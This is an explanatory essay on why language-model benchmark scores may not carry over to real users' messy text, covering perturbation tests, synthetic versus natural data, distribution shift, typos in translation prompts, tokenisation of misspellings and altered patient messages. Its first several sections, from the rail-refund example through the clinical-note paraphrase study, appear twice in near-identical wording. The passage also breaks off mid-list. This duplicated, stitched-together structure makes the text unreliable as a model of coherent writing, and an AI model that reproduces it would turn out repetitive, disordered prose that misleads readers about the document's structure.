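# Why language model benchmark scores may not carry over to text written by real users

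## How test questions differ from what people write

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the whole set and publish its average mark as its score. Other people read the score as a forecast of how the model will do in use. Most benchmarks are curated, meaning that their builders selected, cleaned or wrote the questions. These questions tend to be well spelled, complete and in good order, while messages from actual users often are not. Researchers have begun to measure how much this difference affects scores.

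Here is an invented request, as a test item might put it:

> A passenger bought a rail ticket for £84. The operator refunds 75% of the price if the passenger cancels at least 24 hours before departure, and nothing after that. The passenger cancelled 30 hours before departure. How much will the operator refund?

And here is the same problem from somebody typing in a hurry:

> hi had to cancel my trian for tmrw, 84 quid ticket. im gutted was suposed to see my mum in hospital. they give 75% back if your more than 24 hrs before it leaves, nothing after.. how much do i get

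The user's message differs from the test item in spelling ("trian", "suposed", "tmrw"), grammar and register, or level of formality. The user drops capitals and apostrophes and writes "quid". The user also expresses distress and mentions a mother in hospital. This is extraneous content, meaning material that should not change the right answer. The two texts also differ in information level, meaning which of the necessary facts a text includes and how much it adds that the task does not need. The test item states 30 hours, while the user writes "tmrw", which could mean 30 hours or 14.

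Because the two versions differ in everything at once, an evaluator would learn little about why a model solved one and failed the other. Evaluators therefore prefer to use a perturbation, a deliberate change to one feature of a text that is meant to leave the task the same. The original and altered versions form a matched pair. Across many pairs, evaluators can compare accuracy on the two versions and measure the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes between right and wrong. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%.

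### Natural and synthetic text

Natural text is what people wrote for their own purposes, kept as they wrote it. Synthetic text is text that someone wrote or rewrote for a test, and the methods of producing it have different weaknesses. If a developer has a language model generate the questions, they carry the model's habits of style. An expert may write them while imagining a client or a patient, but an expert knows which facts matter and will usually include them. A program may also alter existing text. For example, *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) used a software library to insert spelling errors into six established sets of questions. That method keeps the facts in place, but people may make different errors from the ones the program inserts.

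*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, examined by 29 reviewers. Benchmark creators wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2%. The figures overlap because most benchmarks combine sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Reusing items also introduces unintended simplifications. For example, Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles harder numbers. Benchmark prompts were also more formal than real requests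 in *RealSWE* (2026), where 86.8% of real requests to coding agents were casual, while 84.8% of the prompts in one standard benchmark and all of those in another were formal.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models (versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) paraphrase 4.6 million hospital notes from MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified patient records. The paraphrases averaged between 260 and 289 words, depending on the model, compared with about 300 for the originals, going by the totals for the whole collection. Their sentences were longer, though, and two readability formulas gave them higher school grade levels, meaning they were harder to read.

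The content changed too. Liu and colleagues ran software that recognises medical concepts on a sample of old and new notes. The models tended to drop terms for medical devices and for spaces and junctions in the body, and to add general terms, such as those for natural processes and clinical attributes. Some of these counts may reflect errors by the software. "Gene or genome" made up 11.2% of the tabulated omissions, which is odd for ward notes, and a program that matches strings could well mistake a clinical abbreviation for the name of a gene.

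Liu and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to split 25 of the notes and their paraphrases into single factual claims and compare them. The original notes supported 90% of the claims in Llama's paraphrases, but those paraphrases kept only 59% of the original claims, and 31% on the five longest notes. Mistral's kept 81%. The sample was small and the judge was itself a model, but results on practical tasks are consistent with a loss of detail. Classifiers that predicted death in hospital or readmission did about as well when trained and tested on paraphrased notes as on the originals. Scores for assigning diagnosis codes, where small details decide among some 8,000 options, fell by 4 to 10%.

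The results depended heavily on the procedure, so they don't show that models shorten text in general. When the models worked through the notes in chunks of about 150 words, they preserved more of the facts but also made more unsupported claims, and the notes were longer than the whole-note versions, at 315 to 482 words on average. The instruction also asked for "high-quality English", which explains some of the longer sentences. And doctors' notes are shorthand between colleagues, which is very different from a stranger's question to a chatbot. Still, I think any test built by this kind of rewriting carries the same risk. A model asked to correct the spelling and grammar of real messages may remove facts along with the mistakes, and then the original and the rewrite are no longer a matched pair.

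## How test questions differ from what people write

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the whole set and publish the average mark as its score, which other people then use to predict how well the model will work in practice. Most benchmarks are curated, meaning that their builders selected, cleaned or wrote the questions. These questions tend to be well spelled, complete and well organized, unlike many messages from real users. Researchers have begun to measure how much this difference affects scores.

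Here is an invented request, as a test item might put it:

> A passenger bought a rail ticket for £84. The operator refunds 75% of the price if the passenger cancels at least 24 hours before departure, and nothing after that. The passenger cancelled 30 hours before departure. How much will the operator refund?

And here is the same problem from somebody typing in a hurry:

> hi had to cancel my trian for tmrw, 84 quid ticket. im gutted was suposed to see my mum in hospital. they give 75% back if your more than 24 hrs before it leaves, nothing after.. how much do i get

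The user's message differs from the test item in spelling ("trian", "suposed", "tmrw"), grammar and register, or level of formality. The user drops capitals and apostrophes and writes "quid". The user also expresses distress and mentions a mother in hospital, which is extraneous content, meaning material that should not change the right answer. The two versions also differ in information level, meaning which of the necessary facts a text supplies and how much it adds that the task does not need. The test item gives 30 hours, while the user writes "tmrw", which could mean 30 hours or 14.

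Because the two versions differ in many ways at once, an evaluator could not easily tell why a model solved one and failed the other. Evaluators therefore prefer to use a perturbation, a deliberate change to one feature of a text that is meant to leave the task the same. The original and altered versions form a matched pair. Across many pairs, an evaluator can compare accuracy on the two versions and measure the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer switches between right and wrong. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%.

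### Natural and synthetic text

Natural text is what people wrote for their own purposes, left unchanged. Synthetic text is written or rewritten for a test, and its weaknesses depend on how it was made. If a language model generates the questions, they carry the model's habits of style. Experts who write questions while imagining a client or a patient know which facts matter and usually include them, though a real client or patient might not. A program can also alter existing text. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), for example, used a software library to insert spelling errors into questions from six established test sets. That method keeps the facts in place, but people may make different errors.

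*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 reviewers of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. Benchmark creators wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2%. These figures overlap because most benchmarks mix their sources. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks.

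A benchmark that reuses existing questions inherits simplifications its builders did not choose. Bean and colleagues point out that when an exam forbids calculators, the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles harder numbers. Test prompts can also be more formal than real requests. In *RealSWE* (2026), 86.8% of real requests to coding agents were casual, while 84.8% of the prompts in one standard benchmark and all of those in another were formal.

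Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, studied how hospital notes change when language models rephrase them. They had three small open models (versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) paraphrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified patient records. The paraphrases were shorter, averaging between 260 and 289 words depending on the model, compared with about 300 for the originals, going by the totals for the whole collection. But the paraphrases had longer sentences, and two readability formulas that give school grade levels rated them harder to read.

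The content also changed. Liu and colleagues ran software that recognises medical concepts on a sample of old and new notes. The models tended to drop terms for medical devices and for spaces and junctions in the body, and to add more general ones, such as terms for natural processes and clinical attributes. Some of these differences may be errors by the software. "Gene or genome" made up 11.2% of the omissions the study tabulated, which is odd for hospital notes, and string-matching software could well mistake a clinical abbreviation for the name of a gene.

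However, a separate check by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models, to split 25 of the notes and their paraphrases into single factual claims and compare them. The original notes supported 90% of the claims in Llama's paraphrases, but those paraphrases kept only 59% of the original claims. Mistral's kept 81%. On the five longest notes, Llama's kept 31%. The sample is small, but the results on practical tasks are also consistent with a loss of detail. Classifiers that predicted death in hospital or readmission did about as well on paraphrased notes as on the originals, but scores fell by 4 to 10% on assigning diagnosis codes, where small details determine which of some 8,000 codes apply.

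The results depended heavily on the procedure. When the models worked through the notes in chunks of about 150 words, they preserved more of the facts but also made more unsupported claims. These versions averaged 315 to 482 words, longer than the whole-note versions, so the results don't show that models generally shorten text. The instruction also asked for "high-quality English", which accounts for some of the longer sentences. And clinical notes are shorthand between colleagues, very different from a stranger's question to a chatbot. The narrower lesson for test builders is that a model correcting the spelling and grammar of real messages may also remove facts, in which case the original and corrected versions no longer have the same content.

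Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer, and its writing is more polished than real customers' writing. *TRACER* (2026) reports that typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences are common in real customers' dialogues and often missing from simulated ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite markers such as "please", compared with 19.9% of human turns. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also reports more hedging and emotional control in simulated users. The evidence on length conflicts. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3% of human turns were short, compared with 1.0% of turns written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in *Lost in Simulation*, humans and simulated users wrote a similar number of words per turn.

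*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that agents succeeded with 63.6% of human customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered information, put up with the agent's mistakes and never lost patience. Because they did all three, it is unclear from these figures which habits raised the success rate.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real search queries from users of the Danish national encyclopedia with three sets of 1,000 written by language models. The real queries averaged 7 words and the synthetic ones 10 to 20. Of the real queries, 21.0% were well formed. The paper estimated that the site needs a language model to enrich over 90% of the synthetic queries before searching, but 27.8% of the real ones.

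Those two percentages seem to be based on different measures. The 27.8% is the share of queries for which ordinary search found nothing. By that measure, the figure for one of the synthetic sets, made of short keyword phrases, would be about 40%. The gain from enrichment is a safer comparison. Enrichment raised the share of queries with at least one source by 14.2 percentage points for real queries and 32.9 for the synthetic keyword phrases. This gap is smaller than the one between the headline percentages, but it remains even though a model had shortened those phrases to resemble what people type. All of these figures come from one site in one language.

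One study suggests that carefully altered text can come close to natural text, at least on a single feature. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) collected vague queries from real users and clarified versions of them, then had a model make the clarified versions vague again by following written rules. Another model, asked to pick out the human original, was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weaker test than checking whether the system under study gives the same answers to both kinds of text.

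### How a score depends on the mix

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs used to train or test a model and the mix it receives in use. Covariate shift is the simpler case in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses the term "distribution shift" for a change in users' prompts after a model's release, relative to the prompts in its training, and measures it with statistical distances between collections of text. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reports that public prompts to ChatGPT became more indirect, more fragmentary and less polite between 2023 and 2025, possibly because different people had started using it.

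Under covariate shift the effect on a score is a matter of arithmetic. Sort the inputs into kinds, and then:

**expected score = sum over all kinds of (share of that kind) × (accuracy on that kind)**

Suppose a model gets 80% right on clean text and 60% on messy text. On a test that is 90% clean, it scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%. If only 30% of what users write is clean, the same model scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66% on their text. The 12-point drop equals the difference in the share of clean text (0.6) times the difference in accuracy (20 points), so it would be zero if the test had the same mix as the users' text, or if the model handled both kinds equally well.

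A second invented model, weaker on clean text and steadier on messy text, shows that the order of two models can change as well:

| | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy on messy text | Test, 90% clean | Traffic, 30% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 78% | 66% |
| Model B | 75% | 72% | 74.7% | 72.9% |

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested whether real benchmarks are this fragile. They recalculated the scores of between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks, giving the items unequal weights. In one scheme, they grouped items on which the same models tended to fail and weighted each item by its distance from the centre of its group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. In another, they drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. Scores on three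 of the benchmarks moved by up to 10%, and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news, there were almost no reversals.

The ANLI result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two models that swap ranks in half of all random draws had almost equal scores to begin with, and random weights on a thousand items mostly cancel out. A real shift moves weight in bulk from one kind of text to another, as in the invented example, and could affect rankings more or less than random weights do. Another finding from Ailem and colleagues may matter more to someone sorting inputs into kinds. The ANLI items that the same models got wrong shared a reason for the failure, such as a sum the models could not do, rather than similar wording or topics.

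Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, have since given the weighted sum a continuous form. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and write the score as a model's accuracy averaged over the difficulties in the benchmark. They prove that the gap between two models on the benchmark differs from the gap under a desired mix of difficulties by at most L × W, where L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty and W is the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to match the desired mix. A lead larger than L × W therefore cannot reverse. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, W is 0.157 when the desired mix is an even spread of difficulty. If L were 0.4, a lead of more than about 6 points under the even spread could not reverse on MedQA.

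Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues measured, 10 had a W of 0.10 or more. The even spread is a neutral default, but nobody has shown that users' questions follow it. Sun and colleagues also prove that if a benchmark has no questions in some part of the scale, a model can improve there without any change in its score. By the same reasoning, reweighting a benchmark's questions cannot account for messy text if the benchmark contains none.

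When a benchmark does contain relevant questions, weighting them can help. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each question so that the benchmark would rank models in the order given by a separate set of preferences. They tested the weights on models with at least 70 billion parameters, none of which had been used to learn them. Unweighted scores put 54% of model pairs in the preferred order for helpfulness, and weighted scores put 78% in that order. With a different measure of helpfulness, the improvement was smaller, from 48% to 62%, and using only the single best task did equally well. The preferences came from reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, rather than from people using the systems for their own purposes.

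*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may still compare models reasonably well but overstate how good each one is. Benchmark scores may therefore be adequate for choosing between two models, but they are less useful for estimating how often the chosen model will be wrong.

### When the right answer changes

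The arithmetic assumes that each input keeps the same right answer. Misspelling "train" or mentioning the mother in hospital doesn't change the refund, but without the departure time, the right answer depends on who sent the message. Two people could send exactly the same message, one 30 hours before departure and the other 14. The first should get £63 and the second nothing. The mix of senders can differ between a test and a live service even when the messages are identical, so this is no longer covariate shift.

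When a message leaves out a detail, the right response changes. A good reply to the hurried message would ask when the train leaves, or give both outcomes with the condition for each. If an evaluator deletes the departure time from a few hundred such questions but marks the replies against the old answer key, a model that guesses £63 gets full marks, while one that sensibly asks for the time gets none. To measure accuracy on vague text, the evaluator needs a new key based on what the user supplied. Only then can that accuracy go into the weighted sum.

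Vague requests are common, though their exact share is hard to estimate. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 English queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, and the model marked more than 75% as underspecified. The sample included only queries of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for detail, so longer messages might well be underspecified less often. Many gaps are also harmless. Someone who asks for a poem without naming a subject may be happy with any poem. The answer key needs to change only when the missing fact would have determined the answer.

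## Misspelt and non-native English in translation requests

Translation is a convenient task for studying misspellings because the instruction is separate from the text to be translated, so evaluators can put errors in one and leave the other clean. Patients' messages and requests to coding agents rarely have this separation.

Early work put errors in the text to be translated. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018) found that the translation systems of the time were sensitive to both artificial and natural errors. PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, put errors in the instruction instead, mostly for classification tasks, and small changes caused large drops in performance. But those changes were adversarial, meaning that software picked them to make models fail, whereas real users don't choose their misspellings for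 that purpose.

### Errors in the instruction

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, imitated the errors that ordinary users make. They started with four instructions, or prompts, from language-model systems at WMT24, a translation competition in 2024. These ranged from a one-line request to a prompt that also told the model to be very literal and add no explanations. A fifth, minimal prompt contained only the names of the two languages and the text, and the researchers left it free of errors. They altered the other four in several ways, as these versions of "Translate this from English to German" show:

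| Kind of error | What it imitates | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic spelling, intensity 0.1 | Common spelling mistakes and typing slips | Trranslate ti from English too German |
| Realistic spelling, intensity 0.4 | The same, at a higher rate | Tranzlate dhiss from English to German |
| Phonetic | Beginners who spell English by ear | Tranzlate thees from English to German |
| Phrasal | Learners' simple or awkward wording | Make this text in German from English |
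| Register | Casual wording | German version of this pls |

The realistic spelling errors follow a 1997 classification of mistakes by native and second-language writers, such as doubling a consonant or confusing "s" with "z". A language model produced the phonetic errors by imitating beginners from five language backgrounds. One profile combines spelling and phrasal errors to imitate a second-language writer, and another combines spelling errors with casual wording to imitate what the study calls a "lazy user". The seventh profile is a control that swaps, drops, doubles or replaces letters at random.

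For spelling errors, the intensity is the probability of an error at each character. If the chosen kind of error doesn't apply to a character, the program skips that character. Partly for that reason and partly by chance, the example at 0.4 has no more misspelt words than the one at 0.1. Phrasal errors have two levels of severity instead of a probability. To compare the profiles on a common scale, Schmidtová and colleagues measured how much each altered prompt differed from the original.

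They used two measures of how similar each altered prompt was to the original. The first, chrF, counts the short sequences of characters that two texts share. "Tranzlate" still shares several with "Translate", while "Make this text in German" shares few with the original request. The second uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical prompts and lower for different ones. A rewording can score close to 1 even if it shares few characters with the original. However, misspellings may also make the small model's embeddings less accurate, which would bias the score.

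The researchers then grouped similar altered prompts together and, for each text, picked one at random from each group, so that a single odd prompt could not distort the results. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model translated 500 segments for each of three language pairs: Czech and Ukrainian, English and German, and English and Chinese. The researchers measured quality mainly with COMET, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

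### How much quality fell

Schmidtová and colleagues report the correlation between a prompt's similarity to the clean version and the quality of the translations. A correlation near 1 means that quality falls steadily as the prompt becomes less similar to the clean version. A correlation near 0 means that there is no steady relation, and a negative correlation means that quality tends to rise instead.

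| Error profile | Average correlation | Range across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random errors | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Phonetic | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Lazy user (spelling and register) | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Realistic spelling | 0.49 | −0.01 to 0.71 |
| Second-language writer (spelling and phrasal) | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.71 |
| Register | 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.88 |
| Phrasal | 0.18 | −0.67 to 0.59 |

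A high correlation does not mean a large drop. If quality fell in a perfectly straight line from 0.80 to 0.79 as the prompt's similarity decreased, the correlation would be 1. The researchers also put spelling errors in the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, which they used to judge other systems' translations. The correlation between the prompt's similarity and the judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.43, close to the 0.49 for translation. Yet agreement only ranged from roughly 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, so the errors had little effect on it.

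The study plots the drops in translation scores but doesn't state their size. The plot for spelling errors covers COMET scores from about 0.6 to 0.8, so the average drop was probably no more than about 0.2, even at the highest intensity.

The correlations are also hard to compare because the random errors went up to an intensity of 1, at which hardly a word is readable, while the realistic spelling errors stopped at 0.4. A wider range of damage tends to give a higher correlation, even if each error does the same harm. The range for phrasal errors was narrow, since there are only so many ways to reword a one-line request. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because such errors appear in their training data. That may be right, but the phonetic errors were also supposed to be realistic, and their correlation was almost as high as that of the random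 errors. Perhaps spellings like "Translejt de follouing lajn", the study's example of a Polish beginner's English, are too rare in training data to help.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares random and realistic errors more directly, because it reports scores at equal error rates. A rate of 40% means four errors for every ten words. The paper tests Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in English, French, German and Hindi, with errors in the task text rather than the instruction. Some errors were random, some came from Wikipedia's edit history, and some came from MulTypo, a program that imitates keyboard slips.

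| Task and error rate | Random errors | Wikipedia edits | Keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Arithmetic problems, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Arithmetic problems, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Translation, 10% | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Translation, 40% | 30.2 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| Translation, 70% | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

On arithmetic, random errors did the most harm at every error rate. MulTypo never alters numbers, which may partly explain why it did less harm there. On translation, the Wikipedia edits did slightly more harm than random errors, but some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which is worse than a typing error. At a 10% error rate, the three methods gave almost the same translation scores. A test with random errors can therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typing slips, but how much depends on the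 task.

Schmidtová and colleagues qualify their results by noting that the choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors. A good prompt with a few mistakes could beat a worse prompt with none, and the minimal prompt did reasonably well but not as well as the best of the others. No prompt was best for every model. GPT-4o-mini did well with a prompt laid out under headings marked "###", while the other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers. For the prompt in the first table above, the correlation with realistic spelling errors was practically zero. They attribute this to its length, because a short prompt has few words to damage. They also kept the names of the languages intact in every version. Real users might misspell these too, for example by asking for "Ukranian", and the model can't do without the name of the language it should translate into.

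The other qualification is that errors harmed the models' ability to follow instructions more than they harmed the translations. In the sample of outputs that the researchers read, most models' translations changed little as errors increased. The scores fell because the models added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source text or paraphrased the prompt. A person could ignore these additions, but a program designed to receive only a translation could not. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

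Models also answered in the wrong language more often at high error intensities. COMET doesn't reliably penalise this and may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. The scores therefore overstate some of the harm to users and miss some of it.

The researchers also tried random errors heavy enough to make the instruction unreadable, such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm" in place of "Translate this from". The models still produced valid translations in many cases. Sometimes they asked for clarification, and once Llama 3.1 treated the instruction as a cipher and "decoded" it as "Fantastical life line gone".

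### What a misspelling does to the tokens

Language models can cope with misspelt words because of how they process text. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Common words are often single tokens, but a misspelt word is usually not on the list, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces that are. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". Leaving out a capital can also increase the number of tokens. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Meta's Llama 2 tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

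The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At first, the vectors for "you" and "neg" contain nothing about being young. To recover the word, the model has to combine them:

1. In the early layers, a component called attention carries information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece.
2. A second component, the feed-forward network, combines that information with the last piece's own vector. If this works, the result is close to the vector that the whole word would have had.
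3. Further layers bring in the surrounding text, which can settle what the word must be.

The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from correctly spelt words that researchers split on purpose. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words such as "poor" into "po" and "or", which Llama 2 recombined well, and "error" into "err" and "or", which it recombined badly. They then copied the output of attention in one early layer from the first case into the second, and the model's later vector for "err" and "or" moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap on average. When the pairs shared their first piece instead of their last, copying attention's output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. They found the same difference between attention and the feed-forward network in all twelve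 models they tested.

Splitting a word badly can lead to poor predictions even when the word is spelled correctly. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Misspelt words are harder for a language model to recover than split ones. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama 2, either split them or added a typing error, and checked whether the vector of the last piece matched the original word. At the best layer, more than 80% of the split words matched, but only about 40% of the misspelt ones did. When a match in any layer counted, the figures were 93% and 66%. Typing errors therefore do harm beyond the extra splitting,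 though a model could still use a word whose vector doesn't match the original exactly.

Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it had answered correctly, then put a typing error in the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. They also looked for neurons, single units inside the network, that were more active when the text contained an error. Many were in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to the use of wider context.

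Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to errors cut the small model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%. It also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons aren't used only to correct spelling. Correcting typing errors may be part of how a model works out any word from its context.

This helps to explain the translation results. In "Tranzlate dhiss from English to German", the words "from English to German" are spelt correctly and an English sentence follows, so the request could hardly mean anything else. Schmidtová and colleagues note that training data contains many examples of two language names with a text between them, so a model may hardly need the verb. Context helps less when an error produces another plausible word, and it doesn't help when somebody types 48 instead of 84 for the price of a ticket.

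### Newer models and other tasks

Later models seem to cope better than the systems of 2018. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2025) added artificial typing errors to 10 to 100% of the tokens in source texts, and GPT-3.5 was surprisingly resilient.

The losses have not disappeared, however. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families on translation, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). With one typing error for every ten words, the average score of the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell by 9.9% for the smallest, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. Larger models didn't always lose less, as the middle Qwen model lost 8.2% and the smaller and larger ones each lost 5.7%. The losses also varied by task, and Qwen's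 inference scores barely changed at this error rate.

Errors in English did less harm than errors in most other languages. Gemma's average rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian and from 47.3 to 42.3 in Bengali. English results may therefore be a poor guide to other languages, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of the research is on English. People who write Chinese or Japanese usually type a word's sound and then choose its characters, so a mistake can produce a correctly written but wrong word.

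In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models up to OpenAI's GPT 5.2 on office tasks, such as summarising a support case or answering a question from company documents. They altered the spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, wording or tone of the users' text and compared the models' answers to the altered and original versions. A model judge decided whether the content of the answer had changed. If it had, the researchers checked whether the quality had changed too. The robustness score is the percentage of pairs of answers in which content and quality did not both change.

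Even when the models received the same prompt twice, their average score was only 94.3, because their answers varied from run to run. With the altered text, it fell 8.8 points to 85.5. GPT 5.2 lost 2.6 points, from 93.3 to 90.7, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 16.7. Like a flip rate, the score reflects changes for the better as well as for the worse, so these drops don't mean the answers got that much worse. The study doesn't report results for spelling separately from the other edits. GPT 4.1 both generated the test data and judged the answers, which could favour text in its own style.

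The results agree with the translation study on one point. Moving sections of the prompt without changing their wording lowered the average score by 18.0 points, about twice as much as the edits to users' text did. A company that puts its customers' messages into a prompt it has written may therefore gain more from testing different layouts of that prompt than from correcting the customers' spelling.

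People who struggle with English can write in their own language instead. When Bogavelli and colleagues translated the whole prompt and asked for the answer in the same language, the average score fell by 15.1 points, a larger drop than the edits to English text caused. Nobody checked the machine translations of the case details and documents, so some of that drop may come from translation errors. The result still suggests that switching languages can change a model's answer more than a few mistakes in English would.

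## Patient messages with typing errors, hesitation and strong feeling

A patient's message, unlike a translation request, mixes symptoms, a question and worries in a few sentences, and a model giving medical advice has to work out which of them matter.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the wording of such messages changes the advice. They used three sets of cases. OncQA pairs summaries of cancer patients, written by GPT-4, with a question from each patient. r/AskaDocs, the only set that is clearly natural text, contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The third set combines cases from the United States medical licensing exam with dermatology cases, all in a clinician's words. After removing cases in which the patient's sex matters, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, the researchers had 61 cases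 from OncQA, 147 from Reddit and 1,333 from the third set.

### Nine ways to alter a message

The researchers altered the OncQA and Reddit messages in nine ways. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, made four of the changes. In one version, it swapped the patient's gender to represent female patients. In another, it removed all signs of gender to represent patients who are non-binary or use gender-neutral pronouns. In the uncertain version, it added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" to imitate people with health anxiety. In the version the researchers call "colorful", it added exclamations and words like "wow" and "really" to imitate people with a dramatic disposition. For example, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colorful one.

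A simple program made the other five changes. It inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, added spaces or line breaks at 1.5%, turned full stops into exclamation marks, or put the whole text in capitals or in lower case. The typing errors and stray spaces represent patients who are less used to technology or know little English, as well as faults in the software that carries the message. But the typing errors are random and produce spellings such as "pastV feWw days", which may harm a model's performance more than realistic errors would.

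Two of the printed examples contain mistakes. The original patient is a 51-year-old woman, but the version with her gender removed lists it as "male", and the version with extra spaces has "male" inserted twice in the middle of her message. These mistakes may have been made only in preparing the examples, but if the models received the same text, some of the effect attributed to extra spaces would come from contradictory information about the patient.

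The researchers tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (70 and 8 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each model played a doctor and answered the message in its own words. Llama-3-8B then read every answer and recorded three yes-or-no decisions:

- **MANAGE:** should the patient manage the problem at home?
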